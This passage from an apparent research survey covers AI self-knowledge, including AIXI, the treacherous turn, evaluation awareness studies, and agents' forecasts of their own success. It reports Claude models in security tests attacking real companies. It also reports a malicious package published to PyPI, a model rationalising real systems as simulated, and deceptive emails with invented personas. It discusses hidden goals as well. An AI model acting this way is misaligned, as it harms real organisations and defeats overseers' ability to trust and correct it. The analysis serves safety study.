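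AIXI's definition also places it outside its environment. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant compare this kind of agent to a person playing a video game. The player can learn that fire hurts the character on the screen, but nothing in the game can reach into the player's head. Real agents run on computers that their operators can edit or switch off. AIXI could learn from experience that a falling anvil breaks its robot arm, but not what happens when the anvil lands on its processor, because it would not be there to observe the result. Its calculations also assume that it will keep choosing actions by the same rule throughout the period it plans for.

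Researchers have made several attempts to repair this. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter showed in 2016 that AIXI can represent its own death in a limited way. Some of its hypotheses are programs that stop responding, so the probabilities it assigns to its possible next observations add up to less than 1. They interpret the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die. Since death brings no further reward, the agent avoids it if rewards are positive and seeks it if they are negative. They also proved that AIXI becomes more and more confident of surviving until it dies, because each turn it survives rules out programs that would have ended there.

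Another proposal lets an ideal agent reason about equally powerful agents by using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the oracle. A program could seemingly create a paradox by asking whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then doing the opposite of the oracle's answer. The oracle avoids this by answering such questions at random. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so neither answer is wrong. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used this device in 2016 to define agents whose hypotheses include worlds with other agents of the same kind. But no ordinary computer can fully implement the oracle, and these agents still can't represent someone rewriting them.

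*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Alexander Meulemans and co-authors including Hutter, has the agent predict its own actions as well as its observations. The agent can therefore be uncertain about its own behaviour and learn about it from evidence. This also helps it predict other agents that run a similar algorithm.

AIXI is a counterexample to the claim that unlimited reasoning power must bring self-knowledge. It may also indicate that a lack of self-knowledge eventually limits what a system can do. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* suggests that an agent that only maximises reward might never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. The example is less informative about language models. Goertzel objects in his IEET essay that AIXI and similar designs would need absurd amounts of computing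 power to do anything sensible. Language models don't simulate whole worlds, and they learn from text that describes language models, so they could form an approximate self-model.

### The treacherous turn and the sordid stumble

If training has given a system goals that its developers would reject, how much they see of those goals depends on when the system becomes able to judge its situation. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's book, describes a future in which driverless cars and military robots have fewer accidents as they become smarter. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a more general system in a closed environment, where it becomes more cooperative as its intelligence grows, and they release it. When the system is strong enough, it starts to pursue its real goals without warning, which Bostrom calls a treacherous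 turn.

In the best-known version, the system cooperates because it understands that people would change it or shut it down if they knew its goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) names three abilities that this requires: deceiving people, understanding its own circumstances and planning strategically. The system needs all three while it is still weak, before it does anything that reveals its goals.

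Some of Bostrom's variations require even better judgement. A system might expect its developers to replace it with another that has similar goals, and so be indifferent to its own termination. It could malfunction in a way that reassures the engineers who examine it, so that they trust the next system more. To do this, it would have to predict what the engineers would conclude and what they would build afterwards.

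However, a treacherous turn doesn't always need early strategic judgement. Bostrom also describes a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it gives helpful answers and earns money, because it has no other way to please the sponsor. Later it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Until then it has nothing to hide, so no test for deception could catch it. If nobody can stop it by then, it doesn't need to hide anything afterwards either.

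In the IEET essay, Goertzel bases his prediction on the argument that a learner with limited resources will find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, just as people find a web of lies hard to maintain. He points out that people who live in a foreign culture often end up sincerely adopting it. He also suggests that a mind can save effort by using the same machinery to be itself and to understand others, which works best if they share its values. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* reports that people sometimes call his scenario a "sordid stumble", because a system with bad values would reveal them before it learned to hide them.

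The fact that pretending takes extra computing power supports two different conclusions. One is that most systems will acquire the values people teach them and so have nothing to reveal. The other is that a system with different values will hide them badly, and only this second conclusion leads to a stumble. Goertzel's thesis also requires that people teach the system consistently and thoroughly, and that the system have little computing power beyond what it needs to meet their requests. A model that can write a long chain of thought before a simple answer may not meet the last condition. In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, a journal article on the same thesis, Goertzel calls it "far from definitively proven".

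One reason given on LessWrong to doubt that values will keep pace with intelligence is that many tasks reward a system for being more capable in general, but few reward it for having exactly the goals of a human. On the other side, *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, by Wheaton, argues that the order in which a model develops certain properties is crucial to whether it becomes deceptive. Wheaton thinks deception is very unlikely if a model understands what its developers want before it acquires long-term goals, since training can then direct it towards what they want. He considers the dangerous orders unlikely.

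| | Treacherous turn (planned version) | Sordid stumble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What arrives first | Understanding that it pays to wait, and the skill to hide | Conduct that reveals the unwanted goal |
| What arrives later | The power to resist correction | Understanding that it pays to wait, and the skill to hide |
| What overseers see in weak systems | Increasing cooperation | Open misconduct and clumsy lies |
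| Evidence in favour | Weak systems that behave well only when they believe someone is watching | Weak systems that pursue unwanted goals even when someone is obviously watching |

The length of the gap matters as well as the order. If a system can hide its goals a few days after it first acts on them, its overseers may miss the failed attempt. If the gap lasts for several generations of models, they should see many such attempts.

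Goertzel proposed studying this in systems below human level, and toy versions exist. In Stuart Armstrong's 2016 post *A toy model of the treacherous turn*, which borrows characters from a Zelda video game, an agent wants hearts, and a shopkeeper who wants crystals has a machine that makes hearts. While the agent is weak, its best strategy is to trade crystals for hearts. Once it can overpower the shopkeeper, it does better by taking the machine. Michaël Trazzi turned the model into software for training agents, in *A Gym Gridworld Environment for the Treacherous Turn*. He uses "conception of deception" to mean the point at which a system realises that it must first behave as people want.

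In Armstrong's game, an agent that learns purely by trial and error can discover that an early attack fails only by attacking early, in full view of the shopkeeper. To wait without having tried, it has to predict the result. The 2025 paper *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents trained in a version of the game did not develop a treacherous turn on their own, even after changes to the game meant to encourage one. The researchers produced treacherous behaviour only by deliberately training agents to show it.

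These agents started with no knowledge of the world. An agent gets little feedback about what overseers do when they discover a hidden goal, which makes a stumble more likely. But a language model can read about deception, punishment and the treacherous turn before it ever acts, so it could understand the value of waiting without a failed attempt. It would still have to judge whether anyone is watching now, and text helps much less with that.

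Evidence from real systems will be hard to interpret, because overseers catch only the attempts at deception that fail. A clumsy lie shows that one system tried to deceive before it was good at it, but not whether other systems have succeeded. Developers' response to a failed attempt can also make the system more likely to turn against them later. If they train it against every lie they detect, it may become more honest or learn to tell only the lies they don't detect, and they would see its behaviour improve in either case.

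## Telling a real environment from a simulated one

A language model may be unable to tell whether its current session is a test, even if it has read about testing, because a developer can write text that looks just like a customer's order or a live server's reply. The difference matters because a payment that moves no money in a simulated shop might empty the account in a real one.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its tendency to believe that it is. Researchers study it mainly because a model that recognises a safety test might behave well only until the test is over. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) add in *EvalDetectBench* that a model might also behave worse in a test, because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences. If the model has mistaken a real environment for a simulation, real people bear the consequences, as several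 organisations did in 2026.

### Asking a model whether a conversation is a test

The Situational Awareness Dataset by Laine and co-authors has seven categories of question.

| Category | What the model has to do |
| --- | --- |
| Facts | Answer questions about itself, such as which model it is |
| Influence | Know what effects it can have on the world |
| Introspection | Predict details of its own processing, such as how many word fragments it splits a text into |
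| Stages | Tell whether a text comes from training, testing or real use |
| Self-recognition | Pick out its own writing from a person's |
| Use of identity | Follow an instruction that works only if it knows which model it is |
| Anti-imitation | Do something that imitating its training text would not produce |

Only the stages category deals with tests, and its items are short excerpts that offer few clues. In 2025 Needham and co-authors built a test from whole transcripts, which record everything that a user, a model and its tools wrote. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine models whether each transcript came from an evaluation. According to Li and colleagues, the best AUROC was 0.83 (guessing would give 0.5). For transcripts of agents using tools, the best was 0.95.

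Li and colleagues updated the method with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They followed each transcript with a closed question. Some questions were directly about whether the conversation was an evaluation, and others were indirect, such as whether anyone would suffer if the model had given a subtly wrong answer. For each model, they used a fifth of the transcripts to find the set of up to five questions that best separated tests from real use. A transcript's score is the share of these questions that the model answers with "evaluation". Needham and co-authors had used the same questions for every model, which Li and colleagues found can lower a model's AUROC by up to 0.08.

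They regard the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice by itself, since a model that can't tell a real environment from a simulated one when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which neither they nor earlier researchers had tested.

### Newer models and larger models

In each of the three families of closed models that Li and colleagues tested, the newest model scored highest. Google's score rose from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. OpenAI's three models scored 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83. Anthropic's score rose from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, but Haiku is a small model and Opus a large one, so size may explain much of that rise. Eight models is a small sample, and the real conversations came from public collections that may not resemble any company's traffic. Still, the pattern holds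 in all three families, so newer models are probably better at telling tests from real use.

The evidence that size alone helps is weaker. It comes from open-weight models, which researchers can look inside because anyone can download their parameters. As a model reads a prompt, each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers average the activations for prompts that indicate a test, do the same for prompts that indicate real use, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, called a probe. They score a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

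In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues applied probes to 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and tested the probes on 400 items from the stages category. They reported that the probes' AUROC follows a power law, so that each tenfold increase in model size multiplies its distance from the chance level of 0.5 by the same factor. Such a law would let developers forecast evaluation awareness in models they haven't built yet.

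Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen models out of their main analysis. Qwen's scores did not rise with size, and earlier researchers had reported that benchmark questions had leaked into the models' training data. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included them after finding that models could not complete the test's questions from the first 60% of the text, which counts against simple memorisation. Manek also asked each model directly whether the items came from a test, where guessing would be right half the time.

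| Model | Parameters (billions) | AUROC of best probe | Correct when asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.59 | 51% |

The largest Gemma model did worst on both measures. Chaudhary and colleagues used the next generation of Gemma, so the two studies don't flatly contradict each other. But a law that holds only for some model families is a poor basis for forecasts. Both studies report each model's best layer, which slightly favours large models because more layers give them more chances of a lucky score. Chaudhary and colleagues also tried three prompt formats on one model, and the developer's default produced a much higher score than the other two.

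A probe also shows only that a model contains the information. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters had the highest AUROC in Manek's study, at 0.87, but when Manek asked it directly, it got 51% of its readable answers right.

### What models write when nobody asks

Models sometimes remark in their chain of thought that they might be in a test. The first widely noticed case was in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus came across an out-of-place passage in a text it was searching and suggested that someone had inserted it as a joke or to check its attention. Li and colleagues describe two later measurements. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in some tests. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

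By 2026, models' remarks about being tested had begun to prevent some evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites an Anthropic document from the same year about an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment. The model had mentioned tests so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

It is sometimes good judgement for a model to suspect a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that many dangerous situations arise only in high-stakes work that companies probably don't yet give to AI systems. A model given such work therefore has a reason to think someone is testing it, however realistic the details are.

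Other suspicions come from flaws in the simulation. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes agents that looked after the crew of a simulated habitat. One agent noticed that all the equipment readings were zero, because the simulated plant had never run. Others noticed that the crew had placeholder names, or that two consecutive readings had the same timestamp. After the researchers corrected these flaws, the agents stopped calling the habitat a simulation in their reports. The researchers caution that the agents may still not have believed it was real.

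An agent that notices its clock is artificial may still think its actions matter and treat the people and data it deals with as real. *Trilemma* (2026) uses separate labels for agents that notice time advancing with each of their actions and agents that suspect someone built the whole situation to test them.

A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is weak evidence that it suspects nothing. Heidari and colleagues gave six open-weight models 1,000 prompts from an honesty test and sampled three answers to each. GPT-5.4 scored every answer from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (changing its behaviour because of the test). At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0, and no more than 0.2% scored 2 or 3. Yet in all six models, a probe of internal activations could distinguish tests from real conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

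The probe also didn't predict which prompts would draw a remark. The correlation between the probe's score and the score for remarks was at most 0.19, and for most models a random direction did about as well. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations of four models along the probe's direction towards the "test" side, the average score for remarks rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points. So a model can hold information about being in a test without mentioning it, and researchers can make it mention tests more often without changing the prompt.

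Training also affects these remarks. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model made at least a possible reference to a test in 0.9% of answers before instruction training and in 6.1% after reasoning training. A newer model that mentions tests more often may therefore have learned to recognise them better, or just to write out more of its reasoning.

### Real conversations that models take for tests

A model that called every conversation a test would recognise all the tests but be wrong about every real user. Li and colleagues measured how often models mistake real use for a test. They had six models each judge about 50 real coding sessions by each of the six, using two questions. The judges wrongly answered "evaluation" 41% of the time for coding sessions by Claude models, 53% for GPT models and 60% for Gemini models.

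The judges were hardly better at recognising real sessions from their own family of models than from other families. Li and colleagues traced the differences mainly to how the assistant in the transcript wrote, and less to what users asked for. An assistant's style is weak evidence of whether the user is real, so the judges seem to have relied partly on a misleading clue.

A model can make such errors and still have a high AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks conversations. If a model gives every test a score of 0.9 and every real conversation a score of 0.8, its AUROC is a perfect 1.0, even though it rates every real conversation as a probable test. Li and colleagues chose AUROC partly because a question that mentions evaluations may itself make a model more suspicious. For the same reason, the error rates of 41% to 60% may overstate how often models mistake ordinary work for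 a test.

Even a much lower false-positive rate would make a model's suspicions unreliable if tests are rare. Suppose one session in 1,000 is a test, and a model suspects a test in 85% of tests and 10% of real sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions, it would correctly suspect 85 of the 100 tests but also suspect 9,990 real sessions, so more than 99% of its suspicions would be false. If the model took less care whenever it suspected a test, nearly all the sessions affected would be with real users.

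"Test" can also mean more than one thing. GPT-5.4 judged transcripts from a set of programming problems and a set of tasks modelled on professional work. It nearly always chose the test when asked where the transcripts came from, but almost always chose a practical task when asked about the motive behind them. Both answers can be true, because a tester can give a model a task that somebody once needed done. To decide how careful to be, a model needs to answer the more specific question of whether its actions will affect anyone outside the test.

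### Anthropic's three incidents

The best-documented cases of agents acting on this mistake come from security tests connected to the real internet. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs from its own security tests in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs a model gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs made up three incidents, each affecting a different organisation.

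All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve hidden data. Irregular, a company that builds security tests, supplied the environments. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other and the machines were online. The prompt also set no limits on where to look for the data. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had left off the filters that stop its public models from carrying out attacks.

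In the first incident, Irregular had given its fictional target company a name that also belonged to a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took passwords and other credentials, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real but continued the attack. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

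In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions in the fictional company's files telling new employees to install a software package that didn't exist. Mythos 5 saw that if it published a malicious package under that name, the company's machines would install it. It would have to publish the package on PyPI, a public registry from which programmers all over the world download software.

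Mythos 5 needed an email address to open an account there, but the first email providers it tried required a phone number. It couldn't find a free number, and it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one without success. It eventually found a provider that didn't require a number, and it uploaded the package. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. Mythos 5 received the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

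Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that on the real internet this would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". But it then decided that the internet it was using was simulated. It didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for the identity of the websites it visited, although they were genuine, and it thought the 2026 date on the systems proved that someone had staged the environment. When automatic scanners began to install the package, it took them for scripted characters, and it never reconsidered its conclusion that the internet was simulated.

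In the third incident, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 others. It assumed that everything it found was simulated and used well-known techniques to break into one company's application. Later it noticed that the machine was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without anyone telling it to.

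The models' initial belief was reasonable, because Anthropic had told them there was no internet and designers of security tests often include realistic details. A convincing website was therefore not clear evidence of a real one. The models differed in how they handled later evidence. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but didn't change what it did. Mythos 5 accepted that a real attack would be wrong, then talked itself out of believing that it was carrying one out. Only the internal model both reached the right conclusion and acted on it.

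The internal model was the newest of the three. Anthropic says the incidents are consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warns that they were not a controlled comparison and that it would need more tests to be confident. The models faced different scenarios with different clues. The internal model also had only one run, in which it stopped. A model that stops in 30% of such runs would have a 30% chance of doing the same in a single run. If Mythos 5 is more capable than Opus 4.7, the more capable model was no better at recognising what was real.

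### Whether the models believed what they wrote

Anthropic based its July account on what the models had written in their reasoning, and revised that account in September 2026. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* quotes the company as admitting that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" on the basis of Claude's own statements. For the new assessment, Anthropic resampled the transcripts (had a model continue again from the same point), questioned the models outside the exercise, and examined their activations.

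What Mythos 5 wrote about being in a simulation doesn't show whether it believed it was in one. Better evidence, or better ways of weighing it, could correct a sincere false belief, but a model that writes "this is a simulation" because the statement allows it to carry on would do the same with better evidence. noze reports that Anthropic had previously seen something similar when another of its models, Claude Fable 5, found justifications for fixing prices.

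Heidari and colleagues found that what their models wrote about tests had little to do with what a probe found in the models' activations, which is another reason for caution. But actions can be ambiguous too. An agent that works hard to register an email account may know the account is real, or may think the exercise requires that effort.

The new assessment also added a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*) and says it found no other case of similar or worse severity. All four incidents took place in tests from the same partner. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed with Anthropic to investigate them.

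### AISI's runs with live internet access

AISI had a related incident in July 2026, although it had connected its agents to the internet on purpose, to measure what they could do with the resources of a human attacker. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two, both in a single run out of 35.

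In the most serious case, Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for words from the scenario. It found a project that matched by coincidence and tried to add malicious code to it. It invented several people to vouch for the code and sent deceptive emails to the project's maintainers. One of them refused the change.

AISI's technical report includes some of the agent's reasoning about whether its environment was real, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes this line: "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." In this run, Mythos 5 got the year right and recognised that GitHub was real, but it still appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the scenario.

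AISI calls the evidence about the agent's beliefs mixed and says it can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. In a post on the incident, Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's plan to delay a comment from one of its invented people so that the comment would look like independent feedback. The plan shows that the agent expected its readers to be suspicious, but not that it thought they were real, because a character in an exercise might also need convincing.

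Mistakes in the task description may have contributed, since in some runs they led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But AISI saw the same kind of behaviour when the agent had the information it needed to solve the task as intended.

### How sure an agent should be before it acts

Suppose an agent in a security exercise finds a server and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is real. It then finds a clue that is five times as common on real servers (50%) as on simulated ones (10%). Out of 1,000 such servers, 10 would be real and 990 simulated, and the clue would appear on 5 of the real ones and 99 of the simulated ones. So the chance that a server with this clue is real is 5 in 104, or 4.8%.

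The agent is right to think the server is probably simulated, but attacking it may still be wrong. Suppose solving the exercise gains 1 point and attacking a real company loses 100. The attack has a 95.2% chance of gaining 1 point and a 4.8% chance of losing 100, so on average it loses about 3.8 points. With these probabilities, attacking makes sense only if harming a real company is less than about 20 times as bad as solving the exercise is good.

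If the agent finds a second independent clue of the same strength, the chance that the server is real rises to 20%, and a third raises it to 56%. These figures assume that the agent combines the clues. If it explains each one away before looking at the next, it starts from 1% every time and never gets above 4.8%. Mythos 5 did something like this when it concluded early that it was in a simulation and then interpreted the scanners to fit that conclusion.

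It also treated at least one clue, the 2026 date, as evidence of a simulation, when the date should have made the server slightly more likely to be real. A real server in 2026 would almost certainly show a 2026 date, while a simulated one could show any date. The date could look like proof of a simulation only to an agent that was wrong about the year, an easy mistake for a model whose training data ended earlier.

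For an agent like Opus 4.7, which already knows that its target is real, the uncertainty is about permission. A real company can agree to take part in a security exercise, so a real target isn't necessarily off limits. The same calculation applies, but with the chance that the company never agreed in place of the chance that it exists. The agent had no good grounds for putting that chance near zero in either the four runs against the website or AISI's run against the open-source project.

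Often the best choice is to find out whether the environment is real. If asking the operators lowers the score by a tenth of a point and they always know the answer, the agent in the example can ask first and attack only if the server is simulated, which earns about 0.85 points on average. When nobody is available to answer, stopping earns nothing, but that is still better than losing 3.9 points. Operators can also remove the need to ask by clearly listing in the prompt which systems are part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet at all if its prompt had done this.

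## Predicting its own success and failure

An agent that finds a way into a server has to judge both whether the server is real and how likely its plan is to work. A failed attempt can waste money or alert the server's owner.

In an early study of factual questions, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and co-authors reported that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. The models could also judge, with some reliability, whether an answer they had already given was true. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues extended the idea from what a model knows to what an agent can do. Naming the capital of France only requires recall, but fixing a bug takes a series of edits, commands and tests, any of which can go wrong.

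### Forecasts before a coding task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had Llama, GPT and Claude models forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. They showed the model a task, told it not to solve the task yet, warned that a later failure would be very costly, and asked for its chance of success in a single attempt. The model then attempted the task in a separate session. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model that could reason first might solve the task and base its forecast on the solution.

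Every model predicted that it would solve more tasks than it did, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve, as measured by AUROC. Barkan and colleagues ranked the models in each family by average score on four benchmarks to test whether more capable models made better predictions. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell at every step up the ranking, and AUROC tended to rise. The Llama and GPT models showed no trend on either measure. Most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models, so the Claude models may only have been catching up with the other families.

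### When to accept a contract

Suppose a contract pays G if an agent succeeds and costs it L if it fails. An agent that puts its chance of success at p expects to earn pG − (1−p)L. This is positive when

p > L / (G + L)

so if success pays $1 and failure costs $1, the agent should accept when p is above 50%. Now suppose that a model's true chance is 35% but it estimates 65%. It expects to gain 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, or 30 cents, so it accepts. On average it loses 30 cents.

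The same error is harmless at other stakes. If failure costs $9, the threshold is 90%, and the model rightly declines. If failure costs 25 cents, the threshold is 20%, and it rightly accepts. Overconfidence leads to a wrong decision only when the threshold lies between the true chance of success and the model's estimate.

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine contracts in a row, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. For each contract, a model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned whether it had worked, and all of this stayed in its context. Each task was one that either all the models had solved or all had failed. The researchers ran a trial for each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of these two kinds of task, so half the contracts at every position were winnable.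 Accepting every contract or declining every contract would earn nothing on average, while a model with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

The instructions told the models that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence, but at the ninth contract every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%. Some models nevertheless acted on their experience. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting at nearly the same rate and earned roughly nothing. More capable models tended to learn more from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

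Sonnet 3.5 made money by starting to use its existing ability to tell good contracts from bad ones, which had not improved. A model's average profit per contract is half the difference between the share of winnable contracts it accepts and the share of unwinnable ones it accepts. A model that accepts everything therefore earns nothing, however well it could rank the contracts. If it instead accepts 60% of the winnable contracts and 40% of the unwinnable ones, it earns an average of 10 cents per contract.

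### Sensible choices based on wrong estimates

Barkan and colleagues also examined whether the models' decisions made sense given their estimates. They grouped the contracts by how much money a model had at the time, then found the cut-off in its estimates that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These cut-offs matched nearly all the decisions. The researchers concluded that the models chose roughly rationally and lost money because their estimates were too high.

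The cut-offs were above 50%, so the models were averse to risk. A model at its cut-off is indifferent between accepting and declining. At a cut-off of 60%, 0.6 times the value of gaining a dollar equals 0.4 times the harm of losing one, so losing a dollar counts one and a half times as much as gaining one. This caution offsets some of the overconfidence. For example, a model with a cut-off of 70% would decline the contract it wrongly rates at 65%. The caution also helps explain why a small drop in estimates led some models to decline many more contracts.

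The evidence for rationality is weaker than it looks. The models wrote the estimate and the decision in the same reply, so a model may have picked the decision to match the number it had just written. The researchers also calculated how much each model valued different amounts of money, and found that more money was always worth more, as rationality requires. But their formula gives that result for any cut-offs between 0 and 100%, so the meaningful finding is that the cut-offs were consistent.

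### Forecasts during the work

The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported fault in a real code repository. Ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, could each make up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and after submitting its fix, it estimated whether the fix had worked. The instructions said that accurate estimates mattered more than success.

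For most models, forecasts did not improve as the model became familiar with a task, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after submitting than after their first tool call.

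The Sonnet models' AUROC rose and then fell. They quickly became confident on the tasks they went on to solve, which separated those tasks from the rest. Later their confidence also gradually rose on the tasks they went on to fail, and AUROC dropped below its starting value. For several of these models, AUROC recovered when they reflected on the fix they had submitted. Models trained to reason at length made no more accurate forecasts than the others, and some did worse.

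On research tasks, forecasts do become more informative, but only at the end. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models search the web for answers to difficult questions and state their confidence at every step. The average AUROC of their confidence was no higher than 0.60 halfway through, but 0.85 at the last step.

They trace the difference to agents changing direction. In one run, an agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried one search after another, then rose to 85% when it opened the right man's page. The earlier figures applied to searches the agent later abandoned. On one set of questions, 87% of runs included at least one change of direction, and the average run had 8.5.

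Size did not help with these forecasts. Averaged over the three sets of questions, the smallest model, with 27 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.86 at the last step. The largest, with a trillion parameters, had the lowest AUROC of the five models, at 0.80.

### Why looking for bugs helped

While a research agent may finish with a web page that matches every clue, a coding agent may have only a patch, or set of code changes, that looks right. Kaddour and colleagues tested how well agents judge such patches, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which fixes average 107 lines across four files. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the code but not run it. It gave its estimate before the attempt in one version, after reviewing the finished patch in another, and after being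 required to look for bugs in the patch in a third.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
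| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Seeing the finished patch did not help the agents tell success from failure. AUROC was slightly lower after the review than before the attempt for all three models, although with only 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. On one task in a web browser's code, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand and warned that the fix depended on knowing the exact name of a setting. The reviewing agent saw a tidy patch and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

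An agent told to look for bugs searches for evidence against the patch. In another task, a library catalogue's search results were missing an identifier, and the patch added one line to request it. An ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to find bugs followed the data further, noticed that another function would still leave the identifier out of the results, and gave it 25%. This patch also failed. The extra work raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

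But a prompt that asks for bugs could simply lower an agent's estimates for all patches, good or bad. This seems to have happened with GPT-5.2-Codex, whose estimates fell by 11 points for good patches and 12 for bad ones. Adjusting its original estimates by formula would have improved its calibration more than the prompt did. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 8 points for good patches and 16 for bad ones, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 5 and 18. For these two models, the search for bugs probably revealed something about the patches, though neither difference was statistically significant.

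An agent can lose its overconfidence during an attempt without getting better at telling which tasks it will solve. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate. But the estimates fell slightly more on the tasks it went on to solve.

Asking other companies' models for a second opinion would not have helped much either. For 87% of the tasks, the three models agreed beforehand on whether the agent would succeed, but only 13% of these shared forecasts were right.

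### Whether newer models forecast better

Some comparisons from October 2026 appear to favour stronger models. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models, with two models of 9 billion parameters. Each model estimated its chance of success on tasks that involved typing commands into a terminal, based on the task description alone. The paper also calculated a Brier score for each model, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower scores are better. The last column of the table gives the score each model would have earned by making the same average forecast for every task, if each attempt counts separately.

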